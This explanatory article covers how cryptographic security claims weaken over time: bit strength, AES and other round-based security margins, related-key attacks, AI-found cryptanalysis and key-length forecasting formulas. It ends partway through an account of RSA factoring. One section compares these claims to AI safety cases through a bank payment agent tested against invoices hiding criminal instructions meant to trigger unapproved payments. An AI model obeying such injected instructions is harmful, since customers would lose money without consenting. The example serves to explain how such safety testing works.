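# Cryptographic algorithm deprecation as a model for managing decaying security claims

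## What a cryptographic security claim says and why it weakens with time

Cryptographic algorithm deprecation is the planned retirement of a method of encrypting, hashing or signing data while it still works. Each method comes with a claim about how much work an attacker would need to break it, and that claim weakens as researchers find better attacks and computing gets cheaper. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the US government, gives these two reasons for planning algorithm changes in advance. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty when they claim that a system is safe, because much of their evidence also consists of attempts to make the system fail that have so far been unsuccessful. The way cryptographers retire algorithms may therefore help them.

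### The parts of a secure connection

Suppose a customer opens a bank's website. Everything the customer's computer and the bank's send each other passes through equipment owned by strangers, any of whom could copy or alter it.

A cipher uses a secret key, a string of random bits, to scramble a message so that only someone with the same key can read it. The original message is called the plaintext, and the scrambled version is called the ciphertext. Once a browser and a bank share a key, a cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard) protects the balances and payment orders that pass between them.

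Agreeing on that key is harder, since an eavesdropper could copy a key sent in the open. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The browser can make a new pair for the connection and send the public key to the bank's server, which uses it to send back a secret that only the browser can decrypt. ML-KEM, a NIST standard designed to resist both ordinary computers and future quantum computers, works this way. In an older method, X25519, each side uses a mathematical structure called an elliptic curve to compute a number from its own secret, then sends that number to the other. Each side then combines its own secret with the number it received to get the same key. Current browsers use both methods together, in a hybrid key exchange, if the website supports it. According to *An AI-found attack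 on lattice cryptography* (2026), the hybrid has been the default in Chrome and Edge since version 131 and in Safari since version 26, and an eavesdropper has to break both methods to read a recorded connection.

The customer's connection is now private, but the other end could be a criminal rather than the bank. A digital signature lets the customer check. The bank's server uses a private key to compute a value from a record of the exchange, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the value fits both the record and the key. Signature schemes work on short inputs, so the software first shrinks the record with a hash function. *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) describes such a function as one that turns data of any size into a result of fixed size. It must be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with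 the same hash value, because a signature on one is also valid for the other.

The browser still has to identify the bank's public key. It does this with a certificate, a short document that ties a public key to a website's name and carries the signature of a certificate authority (CA). A CA is an organisation that checks whether the applicant controls the site, and browser makers ship their software with a list of the CAs they trust. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind HTTPS, sets the order of these steps. The browser and the server agree on algorithms and exchange keys, the server sends its certificate and a signature, the browser checks both, and a cipher protects the rest of the session. Ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes are examples of primitives, the building blocks of larger cryptographic systems.

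### Security strength in bits

Cryptographers state a security strength for each primitive. NIST defines it as a number associated with the amount of work, counted in operations, needed to break an algorithm. A strength of n bits means about 2^n basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. One operation is roughly trying one key or computing one hash.

An attacker can always try every key, so a cipher's strength can never exceed the length of its key. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier treats all other attacks as shortcuts that effectively shorten the key. His example in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis* (2013) is DES, the US standard cipher of the 1970s. An attack on DES that needs 2^39 operations effectively shortens its key from 56 bits to 39.

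The times below assume an attacker who can carry out a billion billion (10^18) operations a second and has to go through every operation in the attack.

| Security strength | Operations | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | less than a tenth of a second | trying every DES key |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days | RSA with a 1024-bit key |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10^33 | 165 million years | RSA with a 2048-bit key |
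| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 trillion years | AES with a 128-bit key |

In 2013 Schneier estimated that the practical limit of brute force was just under 80 bits. By that estimate, a spy agency would have needed an attack that reduced the work by at least 48 bits to threaten a cipher with a 128-bit key. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient.

As the RSA rows show, a key's length and its strength can be very different numbers. RSA is a public-key algorithm that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and known factoring methods are far quicker than trying every possible key. For hash functions, someone looking for a collision can compare every hash computed so far with every other. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of hashes, so an ideal hash of L bits gives only about L/2 bits of strength against collisions. SHA-1, which website certificates once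 relied on, produces a 160-bit hash and therefore started out with 80 bits of strength against collisions. Each part of the connection to the bank has its own strength, and an attacker will go for the part that is easiest to break.

A count of operations also does not show how much data an attack needs. The attack on DES that saves 17 bits requires 70 terabytes of known plaintext, meaning text that the attacker already has in both original and encrypted form, all under the same key. No eavesdropper on a bank's customer would collect that much. Schneier points out in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that cryptographers nevertheless call an algorithm broken once it is weaker than expected, whether or not anyone can use the weakness against a working system. Much public alarm about "broken" encryption comes from the difference between this usage and the ordinary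 one.

### The cost of the best attack known

NIST's definition refers to the work required to break an algorithm, but for almost every algorithm in use, nobody knows how much that is. Cryptographers know how much work the most efficient attack found so far takes. The work actually required cannot be more than this, but it could be far less. When a bank's supplier promises 128 bits of security, it is in effect reporting that people have looked for an attack that takes fewer than about 2^128 operations and have published none.

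One cipher, the one-time pad, has an unconditional proof of security. It encrypts each message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper learns nothing from the ciphertext except the message's length. But the bank and its customer would first have to exchange keys as long as all the messages they later send, which makes the scheme impractical for a website.

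Practical encryption rests on problems that people believe to be hard. It must be easy to check that a key is right but very hard to find it. Whether such problems exist depends on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always find one quickly too. The question was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin reported on it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. A proof that no efficient attack on a public-key scheme exists would also settle P versus NP, so such proofs are far out of reach. Even a proof that some problems are harder to solve than to check would not show that encryption is secure, because, as Basu and Sabin note, there may be shortcuts for the particular problems it depends on.

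Cryptographers prove a good deal about their designs, but the proofs are conditional. They typically show that anyone who breaks the system could also solve an underlying problem, so the system's security still depends on that problem being hard, which remains in doubt. The doubt is greatest for public-key algorithms. Schneier thinks there are many mathematical tricks for attacking them and no theory that limits how powerful those tricks can be.

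An algorithm does not change with age, but confidence in it can fall when researchers find weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two AI companies, announced jointly in December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the algorithms were just as weak the year before, when people had more confidence in them.

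### Why attacks only get better

Cryptographers have a maxim for this: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." Schneier quoted it as an old saying inside the US National Security Agency (NSA) when he discussed a new attack on SHA-1 in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1* (February 2005). In *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (August 2005), he said more cautiously that he had heard it came from the NSA. The attribution rests on his word, but a short argument supports the maxim whatever its origin.

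Let A(t) be the set of working attacks known at time t, and let c(a) be the number of operations that attack a needs. The security strength at that time is

S(t) = the minimum of log₂ c(a) over all a in A(t).

Researchers find new attacks and do not forget old ones, so the set A(t) only grows, and its minimum can fall but never rise. The attacker's cost in money is p(t) × 2^S(t), where p(t) is the price of one operation. Halving that price reduces the cost as much as finding an attack that saves one bit. Hoffman and Schneier made both points about SHA-1 in 2005, when they wrote that the known attacks were beyond the computers of the day but would become feasible if the attacks improved or computing power kept getting cheaper.

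New attacks tend to build on old ones. The SHA-1 attack of February 2005 drew on earlier papers about simplified versions of SHA-1 and the related functions SHA-0, MD4 and MD5. Schneier expected other researchers to read it and develop faster techniques. Implementing an attack in software also reveals hidden improvements and mistakes.

An algorithm's estimated strength depends on the best known attack that works, so the estimate can rise again if someone finds an error in a published attack. The price of computing can also rise for a while during a shortage. Some known attacks can't yet be run. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s how a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves, but nobody has built one large enough. These complications make strength harder to track, but the overall trend is still downward.

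Secrecy is a more serious complication. The published strength is the amount of work required by the best published attack, but a spy agency can also use attacks of its own. The NSA already knew of differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. Academics came to understand the technique only in the early 1990s, and it then broke a number of ciphers they had thought secure. Anthropic and OpenAI are likewise keeping their methods of December 2026 to themselves. The published strength is therefore an upper bound on the work the best-informed attacker has to do, and outsiders cannot tell how much less work that attacker actually needs.

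The maxim doesn't specify how fast the strength falls or by how much at a time. SHA-1 dates from 1995, and for ten years nobody published a faster way than brute force to find collisions in the full function. Then the work required fell in one step from 2^80 to 2^69 operations, a factor of about 2,000, and later to 2^63. In 2009 researchers claimed 2^52. In *Ever Better Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, Schneier expected a collision within the year if the claim was correct, but the first public one came only in 2017, so even an expert who correctly expects attacks to improve can misjudge the timing by years.

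Some new attacks do not lower the figure, because it depends on the best attack known. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an AI model, for certain problems on lattices, the mathematical structures on which ML-KEM rests. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* reports that a group of independent reviewers judged that the algorithm needs vastly more computation to attack ML-KEM than the best attacks already known. The reviewers expect the method to improve.

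A failed attack can increase confidence in an algorithm. The effort the best attack requires cannot rise over time, but confidence that it will not soon fall sharply can grow, provided that capable people keep trying to reduce it. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, argued in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that, if anything, the lattice result shows that the AI laboratories are attacking the new standards and have found nothing better. Schneier had been less reassured. He thought post-quantum algorithms might be more exposed to attacks found by AI than the older algorithms they are to replace, because they are relatively new and people have studied them less. Both men judge an algorithm by how much scrutiny it has survived, but they differ on whether the newer ones have had enough.

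### Recorded messages and old signatures

A fall in security strength harms encryption and signatures in different ways. An eavesdropper can record the customer's session with the bank today and store the ciphertext until a better attack or a faster machine is available, which security engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later". In December 2026 the NSA stated that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, observes that some of this information could still do damage if decrypted a decade later. If the bank has to keep a customer's records secret until 2046, the key exchange and the cipher it uses in 2026 must both remain secure until then. Switching to a stronger algorithm in 2030 protects only the sessions from 2030 onwards, because the bank cannot recall earlier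 recordings that others hold.

The signature that proves the identity of the bank's server needs to stay secure for much less time. Nobody gains anything by forging that signature after the session ends, and a forger in 2040 cannot impersonate the bank in 2026. The risk is that forgery becomes possible while browsers still accept the old scheme. In one respect, though, signatures are harder to repair than encryption. A connection becomes safer as soon as it moves to a stronger key exchange, whatever the rest of the internet does, but authentication, in Valsorda's words, "is secure only once you don't have *any* vulnerable anchors". If a browser still trusts even one CA whose key belongs to a weak scheme, a forger can issue a false certificate for the bank in that CA's name, even if the bank replaced its own keys years ago.

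Other signatures have to last for years, because a signature scheme must hold for as long as anyone relies on its signatures. Suppose the customer signs a twenty-year mortgage electronically in 2026, and somebody learns to forge that kind of signature in 2040. The forger could then produce a second contract, also dated 2026 but with a different interest rate, and a court could not tell the two apart by checking the signatures. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from October 2026, lists this threat as "Trust Now, Forge Later" beside "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" as a reason to change algorithms. Unlike the owner of a stolen ciphertext, the bank can still protect an ageing contract. Before forgery becomes feasible, it can have an independent service sign the contract and its old signature with a date and a stronger algorithm, which proves that both existed while the old scheme was still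 sound.

### AI safety claims and safety cases

An AI safety claim is a statement that a given AI system will not cause a given harm in a given setting, together with the evidence for it. Suppose the bank adds an AI agent to its website that reads customers' invoices and prepares payments. The bank claims that the agent will not send money without the customer's approval, even if a criminal has hidden instructions in an invoice. As evidence, the bank reports that testers wrote 20,000 such invoices and got no unapproved payments, and that a separate program holds each payment until the customer confirms it by telephone.

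A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the payment agent, it would divide the main claim into smaller ones, such as that the agent very rarely obeys hidden instructions and that the confirmation program catches the payment when it does. It would give evidence for each claim and explain why together they keep expected losses below a limit the bank set beforehand. The test result would be part of that evidence. No failures in 20,000 independent attempts gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 6,700 attempts of the same kind would succeed. That figure applies only to the kinds of invoice the testers thought of, and doesn't cover new ways of hiding instructions that a criminal might invent.

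## How security margins leave room for better attacks

The bank's testers know that all 20,000 invoices failed, but not how close any came to succeeding. Cryptographers would learn equally little if they attacked only complete ciphers, because almost every attempt would fail. They therefore also attack deliberately weakened versions and record how much of the cipher they had to remove before an attack worked.

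A cipher's security margin is the gap between the best known attack and one that would break the cipher as deployed. Most ciphers make it easy to add a margin because they repeat one short sequence of operations, called a round. A single round disguises a message poorly, but each further round mixes the message and the key more thoroughly and usually makes an attack much harder. Designers estimate how many rounds attackers can get through and then add more. The usual measure of the margin is the number of rounds that no attack has reached.

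### Seven of the ten rounds of AES-128

AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, encrypts blocks of 16 bytes in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table (the S-box), moves the bytes to new positions, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with a 16-byte round key derived from the main key. The last round skips the mixing.

Analysts reached seven rounds in 2000, with an attack that needed 511 of every 512 of the 2^128 possible blocks. *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, August 2026) still listed seven as the most rounds that any key-recovery attack on reduced AES-128 had reached. It listed nine of 12 rounds for AES-192 and nine of 14 for AES-256.

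The most efficient seven-round attack starts with a table of byte lists that four rounds of AES can produce. Each list contains one output byte for each of 256 inputs that differ in only one byte. In principle, 2^2048 such lists are possible, but four rounds can produce only a tiny fraction of them, and successive refinements have cut the table to about 2^88 entries. The attacker then gets the victim to encrypt chosen plaintexts, guesses the few key bytes needed to undo the first round and the last two, and works out the list for the four rounds in between. If that list is in the table, the guess is very probably right. An eighth round would force the attacker to guess all 16 bytes of a round key, which takes as long as trying every key.

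In July 2026 two researchers at Anthropic, Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, published a version that needs one guess fewer. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found it. The method depends on the S-box, which AES's designers built from an algebraic formula. Let d_i be the value the attacker computes for entry i when building the table, and g_i the value computed from the ciphertexts. The formula links them:

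g_i = s²/d_i + s,

where s is an unknown byte and the arithmetic is that of a finite field with 256 elements. Subtracting one g from another removes the added s, and dividing one such difference by another removes s² as well. What remains is the same on both sides, so the attacker can search the table without guessing the key byte that had stood in the way. This cuts the guesses by a factor of 256. Each search takes more computing, but further shortcuts keep that cost down, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the overall gain at 200 to 800 times.

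The table shows how the work needed to attack AES-128 has fallen. Its figures for five and six rounds come from Jean-Philippe Aumasson's slides for *Too Much Crypto* (2020).

| Rounds attacked | Operations, with year of publication |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2^45 (1998), 2^35 (2000), 2^24 (2018), 2^16 (2019) |
| 6 | 2^72 (1998), 2^44 (2000) |
| 7 | 2^116 (2010), 2^99 (2013), 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 (2026) |
| 10 | 2^126.1 (2011) |

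Attacks on a given number of rounds now take far less work, but apart from the 2011 attack, they break no more rounds than they did 26 years ago. Attacking six rounds takes 2^28 times as much work as attacking five, and attacking seven takes about 2^46 times as much as attacking six.

Nobody can use the seven-round attack, even against a seven-round cipher, because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks under one key. At a billion billion operations a second, that would take 1.3 million years, while the attacker's own computation would take between 24 and 104 years. If the victim's work is included, the total is about 2^105 both before and after the improvement.

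Nobody can run the full attack, so the computing resources it needs are estimated. Nasr and Carlini ran it on a miniature AES with 24-bit blocks and wrote a computer-checkable proof of part of the argument. The model had found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it worked. Work from outside Anthropic also supports the attack. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), submitted the day after the company's announcement, speeds up the same attack through the same algebraic feature of the S-box.

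The model made a much larger difference to LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best attack on 13 rounds had required 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. LEA still has 11 rounds beyond that attack, but breaking 13 rounds has gone from impractical to easy, so a count of rounds means little without the data and computation the attack requires. In December 2026 Meta used AI to extend a statistical test of another cipher, AEGIS-128L, to four rounds, twice as many as before, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026). Neither result affects either full cipher.

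### The attack on all ten rounds

The last row of the table lists the attack from Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011). *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* describes the first attack to recover an AES-128 key from all ten rounds in fewer than 2^128 operations, which left no security margin as measured in rounds. The Register (2011) used the word "broken" in its headline and, after angry messages from readers, added a note on what cryptographers mean by it.

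AES-128 still has ten rounds, which is justified because the attack remains impractical. The attack goes through every key, as brute force does, but saves work by grouping keys that share intermediate results and computing those results once per group. Mazelet and Naya-Plasencia (2026), in *Improved Related-Key Attacks on AES-192*, therefore class it as an improved exhaustive search. At a billion billion operations a second, it shortens the search from 11 trillion years to about 3 trillion. The remaining work is about 46 bits above Schneier's practical limit for brute force.

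The attack also gave little reason to expect much stronger ones of its kind. It has to go through every key, so it can improve only by reducing the work done on each one, whereas an attack that rules out whole groups of keys untested may later rule out more. Fifteen years later, Nasr and Carlini still put the saving at about two bits. Analysts therefore exclude this kind of attack when they say that seven of AES-128's ten rounds have been broken.

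### Skipjack's one spare round

The NSA developed the cipher Skipjack in 1993 for the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, and kept the design secret until 24 June 1998. Skipjack has an 80-bit key and 32 rounds. Within about a week of the design's release, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) showed in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* that removing three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations (XOR is a way of combining bits) would make it easy to break, in about a million steps.

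An announcement forwarded by Perry Metzger, *New papers from Eli Biham* (1998), shows that Biham had a paper on 31 of the 32 rounds by 12 October. The journal version is Biham, Biryukov and Shamir's *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005). In an impossible differential, two inputs that differ in one particular way can never differ in another particular way some rounds later. A guessed key that would produce this impossible combination must be wrong, and discarding keys this way is faster than trying them all.

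Skipjack remained unbroken, but after less than four months of public study its security margin was only one round, while AES-128 still has a margin of three after a quarter of a century. The NSA may have known enough about attacks to consider one round sufficient, but outsiders could not tell whether this was a mistake. Even a modest improvement in the attack could have reached the last round.

### Related keys and the proposal to add rounds

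*Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) presented attacks on every round of the two longer-key versions of AES. The attacks assume an attacker who does not know the keys but knows how several of them differ and can obtain messages encrypted under each. With four such keys, breaking AES-256 takes 2^99.5 operations, fewer than a brute-force attack on AES-128 requires. The attacks work because AES derives its round keys through a mostly linear process, so a suitable difference between two keys can cancel a difference between two messages.

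A bank that picks its keys at random never gives an attacker such keys. The attack matters more for hash functions built from AES, where the message can take the place of the key, because attackers choose their own messages. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) describes AI agents that found a collision for a hash of this kind, using six rounds of AES-128, in 308 seconds on a laptop. The previous practical record was five rounds. In both cases the attacker also chooses the hash's starting value, which is normally not possible with a real hash function.

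Soon after the first attack, Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues described another related-key attack in *Key Recovery Attacks of Practical Complexity on AES Variants* (2009). It broke 10 of AES-256's 14 rounds and needed little enough computation to run on ordinary computers. Schneier responded in *Another New AES Attack* (2009) that AES had a smaller security margin than people had believed. He wrote that designers should give a cipher two or three times as many rounds as analysts can break, and proposed 16 rounds for AES-128, 20 for AES-192 and 28 for AES-256.

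NIST did not add the rounds to AES that Schneier proposed in 2009. Related-key attacks kept improving: the complexity of the best one on AES-192 dropped from 2^176 to 2^124 in 2022, and Mazelet and Naya-Plasencia then reduced it to 2^117, using about 131,000 related keys. In the ordinary single-key setting, the best attacks on AES-256 still reach only nine of its 14 rounds. So far nobody has needed the extra rounds, which would have increased the work of encrypting a block by 60 per cent for AES-128 and doubled it for AES-256. Schneier could not have known this when he proposed them, because a security margin has to be chosen before anyone has seen the attacks it is meant to withstand.

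### Are the margins too large?

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped design the hash functions BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, argues in *Too Much Crypto* (2019) that designers have made security margins too large. He accepts that a new algorithm needs a generous margin, but objects that hardly anyone revisits it after years of analysis have shown it to be excessive, and that margins differ between algorithms for no good reason. His worst example is SHA-3, a NIST standard for hashing. Its designers raised the number of rounds from 18 to 24 after someone published an attack on 18 rounds that needed 2^1024 operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

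Aumasson's *6 years after too much crypto* (2025) checked his proposed round counts against the attacks published since.

| Algorithm | Rounds in the standard | Aumasson's proposal | Rounds attacked by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 7 (6 in practice) |
| ChaCha20 (a cipher) | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 5 in practice |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 8 | none in practice |

He concluded that every proposal had passed. ChaCha with eight rounds runs 2.5 times as fast as the standard version, and SHA-3 with ten rounds runs 2.4 times as fast as its standard version. Some programmers have adopted the idea. A reader commented that a random-number generator in the Go programming language uses eight rounds of ChaCha and that a popular one for Rust uses 12.

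Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha20, considers eight rounds too risky, and Aumasson's own figures partly support that view. The work needed to attack seven rounds fell from 2^238 to 2^148, and for six rounds from 2^127 to 2^57. Aumasson replies that the six-round attack requires two exbibytes of output, more than all the large cloud companies store, and that any attack needing over 2^100 operations or pieces of data will probably stay impossible. This is a fair answer about today's attacks but weaker as a forecast, because the work needed to attack seven rounds has already fallen by a factor of 2^90 and an eight-round ChaCha would have only one more round.

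Aumasson concedes that AES is already so fast in hardware that dropping a round would bring no meaningful gain, and he expects neither NIST nor the IETF, which sets internet standards, to change the official round counts. Using too few rounds could expose messages that eavesdroppers have already recorded, which no later standard can undo, whereas using too many wastes some computing only until a later standard reduces the number. This favours a wide margin for encrypting records that must stay secret for decades, and a narrower one where outputs lose their value within seconds.

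AI has made the dispute more pressing, because a margin chosen for the pace of human research may not last as long if machines do the research. Aumasson (2026) argues in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that ciphers and hash functions have no mathematical structure for a model to exploit, and that people have already explored the main techniques thoroughly. Mythos improved the seven-round attack on AES, but he gives more weight to the fact that it found nothing stronger. The cryptographer Matthew Green takes a similar view in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), describing such ciphers as deliberately messy and hard to untangle.

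The AES result partly contradicts them, since it exploits the algebraic structure of the S-box. But Nasr and Carlini explain that the trick works only once, because every other unknown byte passes through at least one mixing step, which destroys the relation between g and d. The failure to find a stronger attack is more limited evidence, because the search lasted about a week and cost roughly $100,000, and an intelligence agency could spend far more. Anthropic warns against assuming that the models will stop improving, given that a year earlier they could not analyse even the most basic ciphers.

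### Rounds, key length and the choice of problem

Extra rounds protect a cipher against improvements to attacks that already break some of its rounds. They also give early warning, because analysts usually break eight rounds before they break ten. The warning can be short if a new technique breaks many more rounds at once, as happened with the hash function MD5.

Extra key length protects against faster computers and against shortcuts that reduce the effective key length by a limited number of bits. Schneier recommended 256-bit keys for ciphers in 2013 because a large quantum computer would effectively halve the key length. But a longer key does not make up for a flaw in the design. AES-256 has twice the key bits of AES-128, and the related-key attack of 2009 bypassed the extra bits.

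Public-key schemes have no rounds to count. The two users of a cipher share a key and can run the rounds backwards, so its designer can add rounds to scramble the data more. In a public-key scheme, the private key has to undo what anyone can do with the public key, which requires an exact mathematical relation between the two keys. Repeating the operation would not hide that relation. RSA encrypts a number by raising it to a power and keeping the remainder after division by a product of two primes. Doing this twice gives the same result as doing it once with a larger power, and anyone who can factor the product can reverse either.

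Analysts test attacks on public-key schemes using smaller keys. HAWK is a signature scheme under consideration at NIST, and Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the lattice it uses. For the small test version, HAWK-256, this reduced the work of recovering a key from 2^64 operations to 2^38. HAWK-512 was designed for 128 bits of strength, and Aumasson estimates that the attack leaves it with at most 108 bits and possibly as few as 81. For now, its key is long enough to keep the attack impractical. Doubling the key would restore the intended strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal, which is its compactness.

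A longer key doesn't help if someone finds an efficient solution to the underlying problem. Researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, in an hour on a laptop, and no reasonable increase in its key size would have made it secure. Designers can protect against such attacks by choosing a problem that many people have attacked for a long time and that has little special structure, even if the resulting scheme is slower or has larger keys. The hybrid key exchange in current browsers also helps because it relies on two different problems.

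## Key-length tables and forecasts of attackers' computing power

A longer key protects a cipher against faster computers, but the cipher's designer has to decide how much longer to make the key. A bank that must keep a customer's records secret until 2046 needs to estimate how much computing power a criminal or a foreign government could buy by then. Cryptographers turn such estimates into tables that give a minimum key length for each year.

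### What attackers could afford in 1995

*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie et al., 1996) was an influential early estimate by seven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Schneier and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA. They considered only symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key. They assumed that an attacker can do no better than try every key, and calculated how many keys an attacker could try on different budgets at late-1995 prices.

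| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit DES key | Key length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Large company | $10 million | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The time falls steeply between the second and third rows because $300,000 could pay for custom chips. A $10 custom chip could test 200 million keys a second, compared with 30 million for a $200 programmable chip.

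Even the intelligence agency would need about 70 days and $19 million to break each 75-bit key, so it could attack only a few very valuable targets a year. Blaze and colleagues therefore recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. To estimate the length needed to protect data for the next twenty years, they used Moore's law, the observation that the computing power available at a given price doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, computing power doubles just over 13 times in twenty years, and each doubling requires one more bit of key length to keep the same protection. They added 14 bits and recommended a minimum of 90.

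### The machine that found a DES key

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties organisation, tested such estimates in July 1998 by building a machine to break DES. US officials had maintained that decrypting a single DES message would take months on a network of computers costing many millions of dollars. The EFF's machine cost less than $250,000, tried 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours. A network of tens of thousands of computers had set the previous record of 39 days.

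The EFF was a little lucky. Its machine found the key after searching only 24.8 per cent of the possible keys, according to timings collected by Clayton, a Cambridge researcher. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's says the machine would need 4.5 days on average to find a key.

Blaze and colleagues had put the average at three hours for a similar budget, so they overestimated the machine's speed by a factor of 36, or about five bits. The error came mainly from development costs rather than the chips. According to Rambus's page on the machine, most of the money went on research and design, which a builder pays for only once. Paul Kocher, the principal designer, estimated that each doubling of this small budget would have quadrupled the performance. A forecast based on the price of chips can therefore be roughly right for a large agency but overestimate what a small group can do with its first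 machine.

Public demonstrations can also lag behind what others have built. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener presented a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours. After the talk, someone offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85 per cent of the price.

### The Lenstra-Verheul formula

Blaze and colleagues gave one key length for 1996 and another for the following twenty years. Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) gave a formula that works for any year and shows every assumption behind the result.

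Lenstra and Verheul first had to decide how much work is too much for an attacker. There is no natural threshold, so they chose a familiar cipher and a date. The US government adopted DES in 1977 and planned to review it every five years, so Lenstra and Verheul assumed that DES was good enough for commercial use until 1982. A 1980 design for a $50 million machine would have found a key in two days, but they assumed that this cost was high enough to protect ordinary businesses.

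A key in a later year offers the same protection if the work of breaking it has grown as fast as attackers' means. Lenstra and Verheul assumed two kinds of growth:

- The computing power and memory that a dollar buys double every 18 months, which makes 12/18 of a doubling each year.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years, as US national output had roughly done in dollars not adjusted for inflation. That adds 1/10 of a doubling each year.

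Each doubling requires one more bit, and DES had 56, so the formula is

minimum key length = 56 + (year − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10).

The sum in the second bracket is about 0.767 bits a year. For 2000, the formula adds 18 × 0.767 = 13.8 bits to the original 56, giving 69.8, which rounds up to 70. For 2026, it adds 44 × 0.767 = 33.7 bits, giving 89.7, which rounds up to 90. An attacker in 2026 can therefore perform about 14 billion times as much computation as one in 1982.

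For 1996, Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives 67 bits, eight fewer than the 75 that Blaze and colleagues recommended. Blaze and colleagues wanted to keep out an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend, while Lenstra and Verheul were protecting commercial data. Blaze and colleagues recommended 90 bits for secrets that had to last until about 2016, but the formula doesn't require that length until about 2026.

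### How far one assumption moves the answer

Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and redo the calculation. The table shows the results for 2026 with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption changed | Minimum key length for 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 90 bits |
| DES was adequate until 1995 | 80 bits |
| Attackers' budgets do not grow | 86 bits |
| Computing per dollar doubles every 24 months | 83 bits |
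| Computing per dollar doubles every 12 months | 105 bits |

The doubling time matters most because its effect accumulates. Over 44 years, a doubling time of 12 months instead of 24 adds 22 bits, or a factor of four million in the work an attacker can do. An error in the choice of 1982 shifts every year's result by the same amount.

For ciphers, designers can avoid the argument by choosing a key that is long enough under any of these assumptions. AES-128 meets the formula's minimum until 2075, or until 2047 if computing power per dollar doubles every year. Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes hardly more computing than with a 40-bit one.

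The formula has no term for a shortcut that makes a cipher weaker than its key length suggests. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that users would replace any cipher with such a weakness. They also warned that "a single bright idea" could make a popular system much weaker or useless. Their example was a family of public-key systems based on the knapsack problem, which a new type of attack broke in the 1980s. Forecasts of computing prices also cannot account for the mathematical weaknesses announced in December 2026.

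### Why RSA keys grow faster

To break an RSA key, an attacker factors the large number n in the public key into its two secret primes. If the only method were to try every prime up to the square root of n, a 112-bit RSA key would be about as strong as DES.

The fastest published method of factoring n on ordinary computers is the number field sieve, which John Pollard invented in 1988. In the first stage, sieving, many computers collect numbers related to n that factor completely into small primes. In the second stage, the attacker solves a very large system of linear equations to combine these numbers into two squares, x² and y², that leave the same remainder when divided by n. Then (x − y)(x + y) is a multiple of n, and x − y will often share just one of the two secret primes with n. The attacker can find that prime quickly by computing the greatest common divisor of x − y and n.

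The time this takes is roughly proportional to

L(n) = exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

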